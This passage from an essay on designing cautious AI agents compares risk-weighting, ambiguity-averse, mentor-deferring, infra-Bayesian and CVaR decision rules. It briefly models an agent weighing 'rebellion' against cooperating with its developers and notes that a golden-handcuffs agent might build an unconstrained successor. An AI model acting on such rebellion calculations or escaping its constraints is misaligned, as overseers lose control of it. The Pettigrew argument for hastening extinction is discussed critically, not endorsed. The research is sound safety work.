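That proof does not apply to rank-dependent utility because it requires smoother preferences. Safra and Segal acknowledge that rank-dependent utility, with linear utility, can combine strong aversion to small gambles with sensible caution about large ones, so they add background risk. According to Mu and colleagues' summary, the 2008 theorem covers any risk-averse agent whose preferences meet a weaker smoothness condition. If such an agent refuses a small favourable bet under every background risk, it must also refuse highly favourable large bets.

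The agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility avoids this conclusion, but only because background risk removes its caution about small bets. Suppose its wealth is equally likely to end up anywhere within a $10,000 range. The weighting applies to final wealth, and the everyday bet hardly affects which outcomes rank as bad. Taking the bet raises average final wealth by $5 and the risk premium by only about $1.09, so the bet is worth about $3.91 to the agent, which would value it at −$47.50 in isolation. A range of about $2,100 is enough for the agent to accept the bet.

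Other rank-dependent agents have the same difficulty. Mu and colleagues consider cumulative prospect theory, which also weights gains and losses by rank, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimated parameters. Such an agent must accept an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 if it faces bell-shaped background risk with a standard deviation above $62. Mu and colleagues also note that, for any favourable bet, some background risk makes the bet attractive to everyone who prefers more money to less. The 2008 theorem supposes that an agent refuses the bet under every background risk, which no agent who prefers more money to less could do. In practice, the agent must either ignore its other risks or become nearly neutral about small ones.

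Some defend ignoring background risks. In Freeman (2016), *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, the agent treats the bet as a first stage and its background risk as a second. It replaces the second stage with its certainty equivalent before evaluating the bet. This preserves small-scale caution and avoids Safra and Segal's result. It also fits experiments by Mickael Beaud and Marc Willinger, in which background risk made people more cautious.

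But the agent now values the same final probabilities differently depending on how it divides them into stages. In the $10,000 example, the bet is worth −$47.50 if the agent evaluates it in stages and $3.91 if it combines the stages first. This dependence is an awkward property to build into a machine, though people may well think in stages, as Freeman argues.

### The sure million is a gamble too

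Thoma and Weisberg raise a related objection to Buchak's theory. Money matters because of how it affects a person's life, and someone who wins $1 million can still fall ill, lose the money or quarrel with their family. If we count these possibilities, the "sure" million in gamble A is a gamble over whole lives.

An expected utility maximiser can ignore this complication by giving the million the average utility of the lives it might lead to, but a risk-weighted agent can't, because combining outcomes can change a gamble's value. With r(p) = p², a gamble offering utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability is worth 5/9. If the agent first replaces the two worst outcomes with their combined risk-weighted value of ¼, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak agrees that the agent should therefore apply the rule to complete outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about.

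Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize in the Allais gambles with a bell curve around its utility of 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This uncertainty is modest, since the utility gain from $1 million is five standard deviations. With r(p) = p², A is now worth 0.887 and B 0.900, so the agent chooses B, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would.

Changing the exponent doesn't help, because the agent starts to prefer D to C before it starts to prefer A to B. If the standard deviation is 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 produce the Allais pattern. At 0.19, only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 does. Thoma and Weisberg think an attitude this common shouldn't require such precise settings.

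The first of Buchak's two replies is that bell curves are the wrong shape. A million dollars mainly protects people from the worst lives, so its curve should have a high centre and a long, thin tail towards bad outcomes, while the curve for $0 should have a long tail towards good ones. If $5 million also adds only 30% more utility than $1 million, r(p) = p² again produces the Allais pattern for spreads of up to 0.17. Buchak concedes that these figures are speculative.

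The other is that people who consider the Allais choices take them as described, just as people who consider a trolley problem keep to the options it gives them. The theory explains why a prize's safety matters when the prize really is safe. If it isn't, the reasoning behind the Allais choices doesn't apply, and a theory need not reproduce them.

This is a good defence of the theory as an account of reasoning, but it doesn't restore the caution a designer may have wanted. A deployed AI system faces the complicated choices. If it considers all its uncertainty, it will be nearly neutral about risks that are small compared with that uncertainty, and cautious only about larger ones. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) similarly concludes that agents that evaluate extended courses of action would make approximately the same choices under Buchak's theory as under expected utility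 theory.

This result is not entirely a problem, since near-neutrality over small bets is usually desirable. If the stakes of the everyday bet were 1,000 times as high, a $10,000 range of background wealth would hardly affect the agent's refusal. But a designer can't tell from r alone how cautious the agent will be, because its caution also depends on everything else it is uncertain about.

### Is it rational to care about the whole gamble?

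As Ahmed explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, expected utility theory requires what Buchak calls global neutrality. Improving the outcome in one state of the world by a fixed amount of utility adds the same value whatever happens in that state or any other. Buchak rejects this requirement. A person with one life to live may care how the possible outcomes are arranged, for instance how bad the worst one is, as well as how good they are on average.

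Buchak argues that agents choosing means to their ends must decide how to trade a better worst case against a better best case, and that neither their utilities nor their probabilities settle this. Utilities describe what an agent wants, and probabilities describe how likely each act is to bring it about. Two people with the same desires and beliefs can reasonably differ over whether to secure a minimum.

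For similar reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues want designers of AI agents to represent risk attitudes separately from utilities. A user might avoid a restaurant because they fear not getting a table, not because they dislike the food. An assistant that knew this would serve them better when a reservation became available.

Defenders of expected utility can answer that outcomes already include whatever the agent cares about. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail. If so, the zeros in B and C are different outcomes and the algebraic contradiction disappears. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. This preserves the axioms, but a designer would then have to assign utilities to outcomes that include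 the gambles that produced them, which is hardly simpler than choosing r.

The philosopher James Joyce instead thinks that people treat the sure million as already theirs and overreact to the thought of losing it. Buchak accepts that this would be irrational and may explain some choices. She cites a small study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern for health outcomes. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit her theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture.

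### Weighting by value instead of rank

A risk-weighted agent can also have an odd aversion to choosing at random between options it considers equally good. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, it values a sure $25 the same as a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If a second coin toss decides which of the two it gets, it faces a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100. It values this gamble at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = $18.75, so it would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the second toss.

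Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, regard this as irrational. They defend the betweenness axiom, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options is also indifferent to randomising over them. They also object that both Buchak's theory and expected utility theory make risk matter in the same way for loose change as for millions. Their alternative is weighted-linear utility, which bases an outcome's extra weight on how good it is and not on its rank:

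V = Σ w(x) p(x) u(x) / Σ w(x) p(x)

The weight w(x) falls as x gets better. If two gambles both have value V, each one's numerator is V times its denominator. Mixing the gambles averages their numerators and their denominators, so any random mixture also has value V.

Their working example, which Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, is w(x) = 1/(1 + x^¼) for a sum of x dollars. Suppose an agent has linear utility, applies w to final wealth and has no other wealth. It values the four Allais gambles at $1 million, about $956,000, about $11,500 and about $3,800, which gives the usual Allais preferences without a concave utility function.

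The agent also does well on the everyday bet. With $100,000, it values the bet at about $4.97, and it refuses only if its wealth is below about $450. In the disaster case, an agent with $1 million weights a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything at about 33 times its probability, so it wants about $33 to take the risk. A risk-neutral agent wants $1, and the agent with r(p) = p² wants $2. The weighted-linear agent's $33 seems a reasonable premium for risking ruin, and the agent can still function in ordinary life.

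If the agent has no other wealth, it prefers a guaranteed $1 billion to an even chance of $1 trillion. But in the test case, where the payment has a 51% chance of arriving, the payment would have to be about $950 billion for the agent to prefer it. The agent gives so much weight to ending up with nothing that it will give up almost any prize to rule that out, but it will give up very little to reduce the probability from 50% to 49%.

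Weighted-linear utility doesn't escape Rabin's problem in general. Safra and Segal prove that their results apply to it, so an agent that refuses the everyday bet over a wide range of wealth would also refuse absurdly good gambles. The agent in Williamson and Bottomley's example avoids this because it accepts the bet at almost every level of wealth. A designer who chose a steeper weight to make the agent cautious about small sums would lose that protection.

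### Risk aversion and human extinction

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes may seem an obvious way to make an agent protect humanity. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that it could have the opposite effect. The argument has four premises:

1. A long future could contain vast amounts of happiness, but it could also contain vast amounts of misery. Extinction would prevent both.
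2. Efforts to prevent extinction raise the chance of a long happy future, and they also raise the chance of a long miserable one by a smaller amount.
3. Morality requires us to choose by a rule that is averse to risk.
4. Under such a rule, the added chance of misery can outweigh the larger added chance of happiness.

If all four are true, a person who wants to do the most good should hasten extinction instead of delaying it.

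A simple model shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose a long miserable future has a utility of −1 and a probability of 10%, extinction has a utility of 0 and a probability of 50%, and a long happy future has a utility of 1 and a probability of 40%. A project would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, adding 0.8 points to the chance of happiness and 0.2 to the chance of misery. The project increases expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² would also favour it, because it raises the risk-weighted value of the future from −0.0300 to −0.0271. But for an agent with r(p) = p³, the project lowers that value from −0.2070 to −0.2079, so this agent would rather make extinction slightly more likely.

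The conclusion therefore depends on how risk-averse the agent is and how good it expects the future to be. In this model, an agent with r(p) = p² opposes the project only if each point of added misery comes with fewer than 2.25 points of added happiness. It would choose certain extinction over certain survival only if survival had more than a 29% chance of leading to misery. A CARA agent that applied its curve to human welfare could prefer extinction because of a one-in-a-million chance of a hellish future, so the weighting is the less dangerous specification.

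Much of the argument depends on the third premise. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew defends it as a moral requirement and not just a permissible personal attitude. One argument for this is that reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, so anyone who acts on behalf of others should take their attitudes into account and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Since the long-term future could affect an enormous number of people, some of them very cautious, we should be very cautious too.

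Each step is open to doubt. Deferring to cautious people makes sense when a doctor proposes a risky treatment, because the patient can refuse it and go on living. It is less clear what we owe to the attitudes of people who will exist only if we take the risk. It is also not obvious that the most cautious people should count for more than everyone else, especially when hastening extinction would kill people who have not agreed to it.

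The second premise is open to a different response, because we can try to make the future better as well as longer. Turning a possible miserable future into a happy one is an improvement under every weighting function, and a larger one than turning it into extinction. A cautious person who thinks such efforts can succeed therefore has a reason to work on them. If they are unlikely to succeed, she still has to compare delaying extinction with hastening it.

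Pettigrew recognises that the conclusion will trouble many people and examines how they might resist it. Someone who is certain that hastening extinction is wrong can reject the risk-averse rule, the assumption that only total happiness and misery matter, or the view that we should always do whatever has the best consequences. Constraints on what an AI system may do to people would rule out the worst actions. But a designer who relied on the weighting alone could not tell whether the agent's caution would protect humanity without knowing how likely the agent thought a miserable future was.

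## Aversion to unknown probabilities

Concave utility and risk weighting both require a definite probability for every outcome. Nobody has a well-founded probability for a miserable far future, or for many other disasters a cautious AI should avoid. Another family of rules gives the agent many probability estimates instead of one and makes it plan with the unfavourable ones in mind. Such an agent is averse to ambiguity, which means it prefers known odds to unknown ones.

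### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before someone draws a ball, the agent chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
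| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that people pick the bet with known odds both times. Red wins with probability 1/3, while black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while red or yellow could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

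No single set of probabilities for the colours fits both choices. An expected utility maximiser that prefers betting on red to betting on black must think red more likely than black. If it also prefers betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, then P(black) + P(yellow) must exceed P(red) + P(yellow), so it must think black more likely than red. Changing the utility function or weighting outcomes by rank doesn't help. Each bet has only two outcomes, so an agent with one probability per colour picks the bet that is more likely to win.

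The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so Savage's version of the independence axiom requires the agent to ignore that payoff when choosing between them. Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people would reject this requirement even after thinking it over.

### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that a coin can remove the ambiguity. An agent that may bet on either black or yellow can flip a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn contains b black balls, the agent wins with probability ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90, which is 1/3 whatever b is. A bet on red offers the same probability, so the agent has no reason to pay extra for red.

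The coin helps only if the agent can choose which colour to bet on. Ellsberg did not give his readers that choice, and noted that doing so might change their answers. Saito (2011) argues in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* that the timing of the flip may also matter. If the coin lands after the draw, a black or yellow ball gives the agent a 50% chance of winning. If it lands before the draw, the agent is left with a bet on one colour, say, black, whose probability is still unknown, and may want to flip again.

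A designer can make software stick to its first coin flip, so Raiffa's objection is stronger for machines than for people. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) also shows that an ambiguity-averse agent can be exploited if it can't randomise. For example, suppose careful work costs an agent $10 of effort and is equally likely to produce result A or result B. One effortless shortcut always produces A, and another always produces B. No ordinary contract can induce careful work, because one of the shortcuts always gets the better-paid result. But an employer can promise $22 for one of the two results without revealing which. Careful work then earns $11 on average whichever result pays, while each shortcut might earn nothing, so an agent that judges each option by its worst case does the careful work. If the agent can flip a coin to choose between the shortcuts, it earns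 the same $11 on average without the effort.

Raiffa's trick needs two options, each of which does well exactly when the other does badly. There is usually no such pair when a catastrophe is possible, so the trick is of little help in those cases.

### Planning for the worst estimate

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule its axioms in 1989. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set C of probability distributions and values an option f at its lowest expected utility:

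V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Let $100 have a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, and let C contain every possible mix of black and yellow balls. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a bet on black 0, while a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" 2/3, so the agent makes the usual choices. It makes the same choices with a much smaller C. If it is sure that between 25 and 35 balls are black, the bet on black is worth 0.28 and the bet on "red or yellow" 0.61, while the other two values stay the same.

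*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes a theorem that treats each distribution as one expert's opinion. Maxmin is the only complete ranking that meets two conditions. The agent follows the experts whenever they all agree, and it takes a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless they all agree that the uncertain option is at least as good. One dissenting expert can therefore veto any uncertain option, however little evidence supports the dissent. The agent may also come to regret its plans as it learns more, unless the set of distributions has a special "rectangular" form. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein count problems of this kind against ambiguity aversion itself.

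### Softer rules

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each distribution a weight μ(p):

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)])

A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity, just as a concave utility function makes it averse to risk. If φ is linear, the agent averages the distributions and maximises expected utility. The more concave φ is, the more weight the agent gives to unfavourable distributions, and in the limit it follows the maxmin rule. If the agent thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root, a bet on black has a value of ½ × √0 + ½ × √(2/3) = 0.41, the same as a bet with a known 17% chance of winning.

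Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the fixed set with a penalty c(p) on implausible distributions:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

If the penalty is zero inside a set of distributions and infinite outside it, the agent follows the maxmin rule. A gentler penalty lets the agent consider far-fetched distributions, but only when they would make a large difference. In the urn example, suppose the penalty is half the distance between P(black) and 1/3. A bet on black is then worth 1/6, because the worst case is an urn with no black balls, where the expected payoff is 0 and the penalty adds 1/6.

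Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences are a special case. The agent has one best-guess distribution q, and the penalty is θ times the relative entropy R(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when p equals q and grows as they diverge. A small θ means the agent has little confidence in q.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], and let p* be the distribution q × exp(−u/θ)/Z, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. Substituting p* into the definition of relative entropy gives

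R(p, p*) = R(p, q) + E_p[u]/θ + ln Z

Multiplying by θ and rearranging gives

E_p[u] + θR(p, q) = θR(p, p*) − θ ln Z

The left-hand side is what the agent minimises. On the right, only the first term depends on p, and its lowest value is zero, when p equals p*. The minimum is therefore

V = −θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

This is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with α = 1/θ, applied to utility instead of money. If the agent's utility is linear in money, it makes the same choices as that CARA agent, but it does so because it distrusts its own probabilities.

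The multiplier rule therefore can't explain Ellsberg's choices if q gives each colour a probability of 1/3, because red and black then have the same value. To explain them, the penalty has to apply to the contents of the urn, with the draw treated as an ordinary risk. The values in the table are calculated this way, using θ = ½ and the same two possible urns as in the smooth example. Each value is expressed as the known chance of winning $100 that the agent would find equally good.

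| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, any mix possible | 33% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Smooth, φ = square root | 33% | 17% | 62% | 67% |
| Variational, penalty as above | 33% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| Multiplier, θ = ½ | 33% | 23% | 56% | 67% |

### Machina's examples

In 2009, Mark Machina published two examples that pose problems for these rules. In the first, an urn contains 100 balls, of which fifty are numbered 1 or 2 and fifty are numbered 3 or 4.

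| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Q | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| R | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Let n be the number of balls marked 2, and m the number marked 3. The average payoff is 2,000 + 80m for Q and 2,000 + 80n for R. For P it is 2,000 + 40n + 40m, which is halfway between the other two whatever the urn contains. R is the mirror image of Q, so an agent that knows nothing more about the urn should find them equally good. With linear utility, all the rules above rank P at least as high as Q, because none of them ranks a blend of two equally good options below either one. Yet someone could prefer Q because it pays a sure $4,000 on half the balls, and only the payoff on the other half is ambiguous.

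Machina's second urn has 101 balls, and the extra one carries a 3 or a 4.

| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| T | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| X | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Y | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Swapping the payments on 2 and 3 turns S into T and X into Y. The extra ball makes this swap slightly favourable. A person might still choose S over T, because S has known odds, and then choose Y over X, because both are ambiguous anyway. With linear utility, the maxmin and variational rules don't allow this pair of choices. Y depends twice as strongly as X on the unknown numbers, so an agent that rejects T as too ambiguous must also reject Y.

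Machina designed the examples to challenge Choquet expected utility, which extends rank-dependent utility to unknown probabilities. Aurélien Baillon, Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido showed in 2011 that they also pose problems for the maxmin, variational and smooth models. This counts against the models as descriptions of how people choose. It matters less to a designer, because neither Q nor Y is the safer choice.

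### How wide should the set be?

The designer's main problem is choosing which distributions the agent should consider. A maxmin agent with linear utility accepts the everyday bet, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, if it knows the coin is fair, as a risk-neutral agent would. If it thinks the chance of winning is somewhere between 45% and 55%, it plans for 45% and refuses. It refuses whenever the distributions it considers include one with a chance of winning below 47.6%. Refusals that come from pessimism about the odds, like this one, don't lead to the absurd refusals in Rabin's theorem.

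In the long shot, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on which probability is ambiguous. Suppose the agent is sure that it has a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating, but thinks a rebellion's chance of success could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it is risk-neutral and assumes the worst case, it cooperates for 0.10/0.51, or about 20%, of the prize, compared with 98% if it knew the rebellion had a 50% chance. With CARA utility and an α of 0.01, the price falls from $393 to about $22. But if the rebellion has a known 50% chance of success and the chance of payment could be as low as 40%, no payment is enough to make the CARA agent cooperate. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes rebellion less attractive only if the agent trusts its developers more than it trusts its own plans.

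In the disaster case, suppose the probability of the loss L is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The maxmin agent uses the highest probability, one in a thousand, so it accepts the risk for a gain g only if L is less than 999 times g. It treats the possible death of eight billion people as equivalent to eight million certain deaths. The next table shows how its choices depend on the highest probability in the range. The last column assumes the agent values a life at $10 million.

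| Highest probability of disaster in the set | Most it will risk for $10 | Gain it needs to accept the risk for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 million | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $99,990 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,990 | $10,010 |
| 1 in 10 | $90 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 2 | $10 | $10 million |

If the set contains only the first estimate, the agent is risk-neutral and the rule adds no caution. If the set contains every distribution, every action leads to certain disaster under at least one of them. If doing nothing does too, all the options tie and the rule gives no guidance. If the designer treats doing nothing as safe, the agent always does nothing.

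The smooth rule makes the edge of the set less important. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its weight to a loss probability of one in a million and 1% to one in a thousand. If φ is nearly straight, the agent acts as if the probability were about 11 in a million and will risk losing up to about $910,000 to gain $10. The designer still has to choose the weights, and the result depends mostly on the weight of the most alarming estimate. The multiplier rule in effect widens the set as the stakes rise. With linear utility, a θ of $1 million and a best guess of one in a million, the agent treats a $13.8 million loss as having a probability of about one half.

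Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested the effect of width in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten slot-machine arms. If a reward was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended. A guardrail blocked an arm if, under any theory in a set of plausible theories, its chance of causing an explosion exceeded a limit. To choose the set, the researchers ranked the theories from most to least probable and kept each one whose probability was at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

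With α close to 1, the set was so small that the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, and the agent earned little. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that if α is below δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the danger. The simulation began with 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore tends to need the very wide sets that made the agent nearly useless.

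### An agent that asks for help

An agent with a wide set need not freeze if someone else can choose for it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that can defer to a mentor, such as a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent starts with a probability for each of many world-models and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. If this worst-case reward is zero, the lowest possible, it asks the mentor to act. It also asks at random, more often when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the worst-case reward.

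The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The number c compares this with the probability of a rival model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can separate the two models before E happens. If the set is wide enough to include the rival, any action that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or defers. The designers don't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it.

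Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that its actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program with limited computing resources could recognise E.

The set must be extremely wide. If w and c are both one in a thousand, the agent can leave out at most one part in 20 million of its belief for 95% confidence. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help by raising the probability of the true model. If that probability reached one half, the agent could leave out one part in 40,000. The full calculation is still intractable for any rich class of models.

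### Golden handcuffs

A later design reaches a similar result without a set of distributions. In Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the agent's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its single prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It defers to a mentor whenever its expected average reward falls to −1. If L is about a million, a two-in-a-million chance of permanently receiving the worst reward is enough to make it defer.

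Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't be the first to cause E if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Every ten bits added to K therefore make the required L about a thousand times larger. They also show how fast the agent learns, which the 2020 paper did not. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than the two-thirds power of time, so a run a thousand times as long has roughly a hundred times as many such steps.

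Both agents treat good surprises like bad ones. If curing a disease would be unprecedented, either agent may leave it to a mentor who can't do it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent can't be computed exactly, and that it might build a successor without the same constraints.

A real system would have to use a learned approximation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that a small average error offers limited reassurance, because the errors can be concentrated in rare situations and a planner tends to seek out situations where its model is too optimistic. Suwandi derives a cautious threshold that ensures the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. Even then, the approximate agent may cause an event that the ideal agent would avoid.

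The mentor also has to be someone the agent can learn from. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any learning algorithm either keeps asking for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of questions and the extra risk fall towards zero over longer runs. Reducing the extra risk this far is demanding because small risks accumulate.

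### Infra-Bayesianism

These agents assume that one of their models is exactly right, which is unrealistic for a machine that is part of the world it models. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, drops this assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) may predict something about the results of one recommended action and nothing about the alternatives.

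The agent gives each hypothesis a probability w and evaluates it by its worst distribution:

V(f) = Σ w × (lowest expected utility of f under that hypothesis)

This decision rule is ordinary expected utility maximization if every hypothesis contains one distribution, and maxmin if there is only one hypothesis. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent records the value those futures would have had, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

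The theory's guarantees are bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Regret here is measured against the highest worst-case reward achievable under the true hypothesis. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on this regret for bandit problems in which each arm has a set of possible distributions. The true hypothesis must still be on the agent's list, but it can be incomplete as long as what it does specify is correct.

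*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, for small problems without lasting consequences. In one test, the first of two arms paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

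In a second test, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the 70% arm could also trigger a trap with a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a rate of 65%, but one that correctly put it at 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

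When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 0%, compared with 1.5% for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times. Avoiding a loss of 1,000 may justify that much regret, but the agent would have incurred it however rare the risky worlds were.

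## Tail risk measures

Maxmin and infra-Bayesian agents are cautious because they consider many probability distributions. An agent can also be cautious with a single distribution if it scores each option by its lower tail, the worst few per cent of possible outcomes. Banks have long measured risk this way, and researchers now train AI systems on similar scores.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Consider a gamble with ten equally likely payoffs, in dollars:

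−900, −100, −20, 0, 40, 60, 100, 150, 270, 900

Its average payoff is $50. Its value at risk (VaR) at level α is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction α of cases:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

At the 20% level this is −$100, because there is a 20% chance of getting −$100 or less. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff within that worst fraction, which is also the average of the VaRs at every level up to α:

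CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(X) dβ

At the 20% level, CVaR is the average of −$900 and −$100, which is −$500. At the 5% level, the whole tail lies within the 10% chance of losing $900, so both measures equal −$900.

If the worst payoff were −$9,000 instead of −$900, CVaR at the 20% level would fall to −$4,550, but VaR would stay at −$100. For this reason, Luo and Delage (2026) warn in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that an agent trained to maximise VaR may not avoid catastrophes.

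VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose two independent bonds each cost $100, and each has a 96% chance of paying back $105 and a 4% chance of paying nothing. An investor who puts $200 into one of them has a 4% chance of a loss, so VaR at the 5% level is a gain of $10. An investor who buys one of each has a 7.84% chance that at least one fails, so VaR is a loss of $95. VaR therefore ranks putting everything into one bond higher, although the investor is then 25 times as likely to lose the full $200. CVaR ranks buying both higher, at about −$98 compared with −$158 for a single bond.

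### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms that rule out this kind of result. Let ρ(X) be the risk of X, with higher numbers meaning more risk:

- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions never creates extra risk.
- Homogeneity: ρ(kX) = k × ρ(X) for any positive k, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
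- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every case, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k, so adding a sure $10 lowers the risk by $10.

VaR satisfies all of them except subadditivity. CVaR, with its sign reversed, satisfies all four. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* shows that this holds even for gambles with a finite number of outcomes.

Measures that satisfy the axioms are called coherent, which is misleading here because the axioms concern a single gamble at a single time. An agent that maximises CVaR may still abandon its own plan halfway through. In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (2002), Artzner and colleagues themselves stress that risk over several periods raises new issues, such as how to use information that arrives along the way.

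Homogeneity is a doubtful requirement for an agent that faces stakes of very different sizes. If the agent's utility is linear in money, homogeneity requires it to be just as cautious about a bet for pennies as about the same bet for millions.

### CVaR as a weighting and as a worst case

CVaR is a rank-dependent rule whose weighting function is zero up to a cut-off. At the 5% level,

r(p) = 0 if p ≤ 0.95, and r(p) = 20 × (p − 0.95) otherwise

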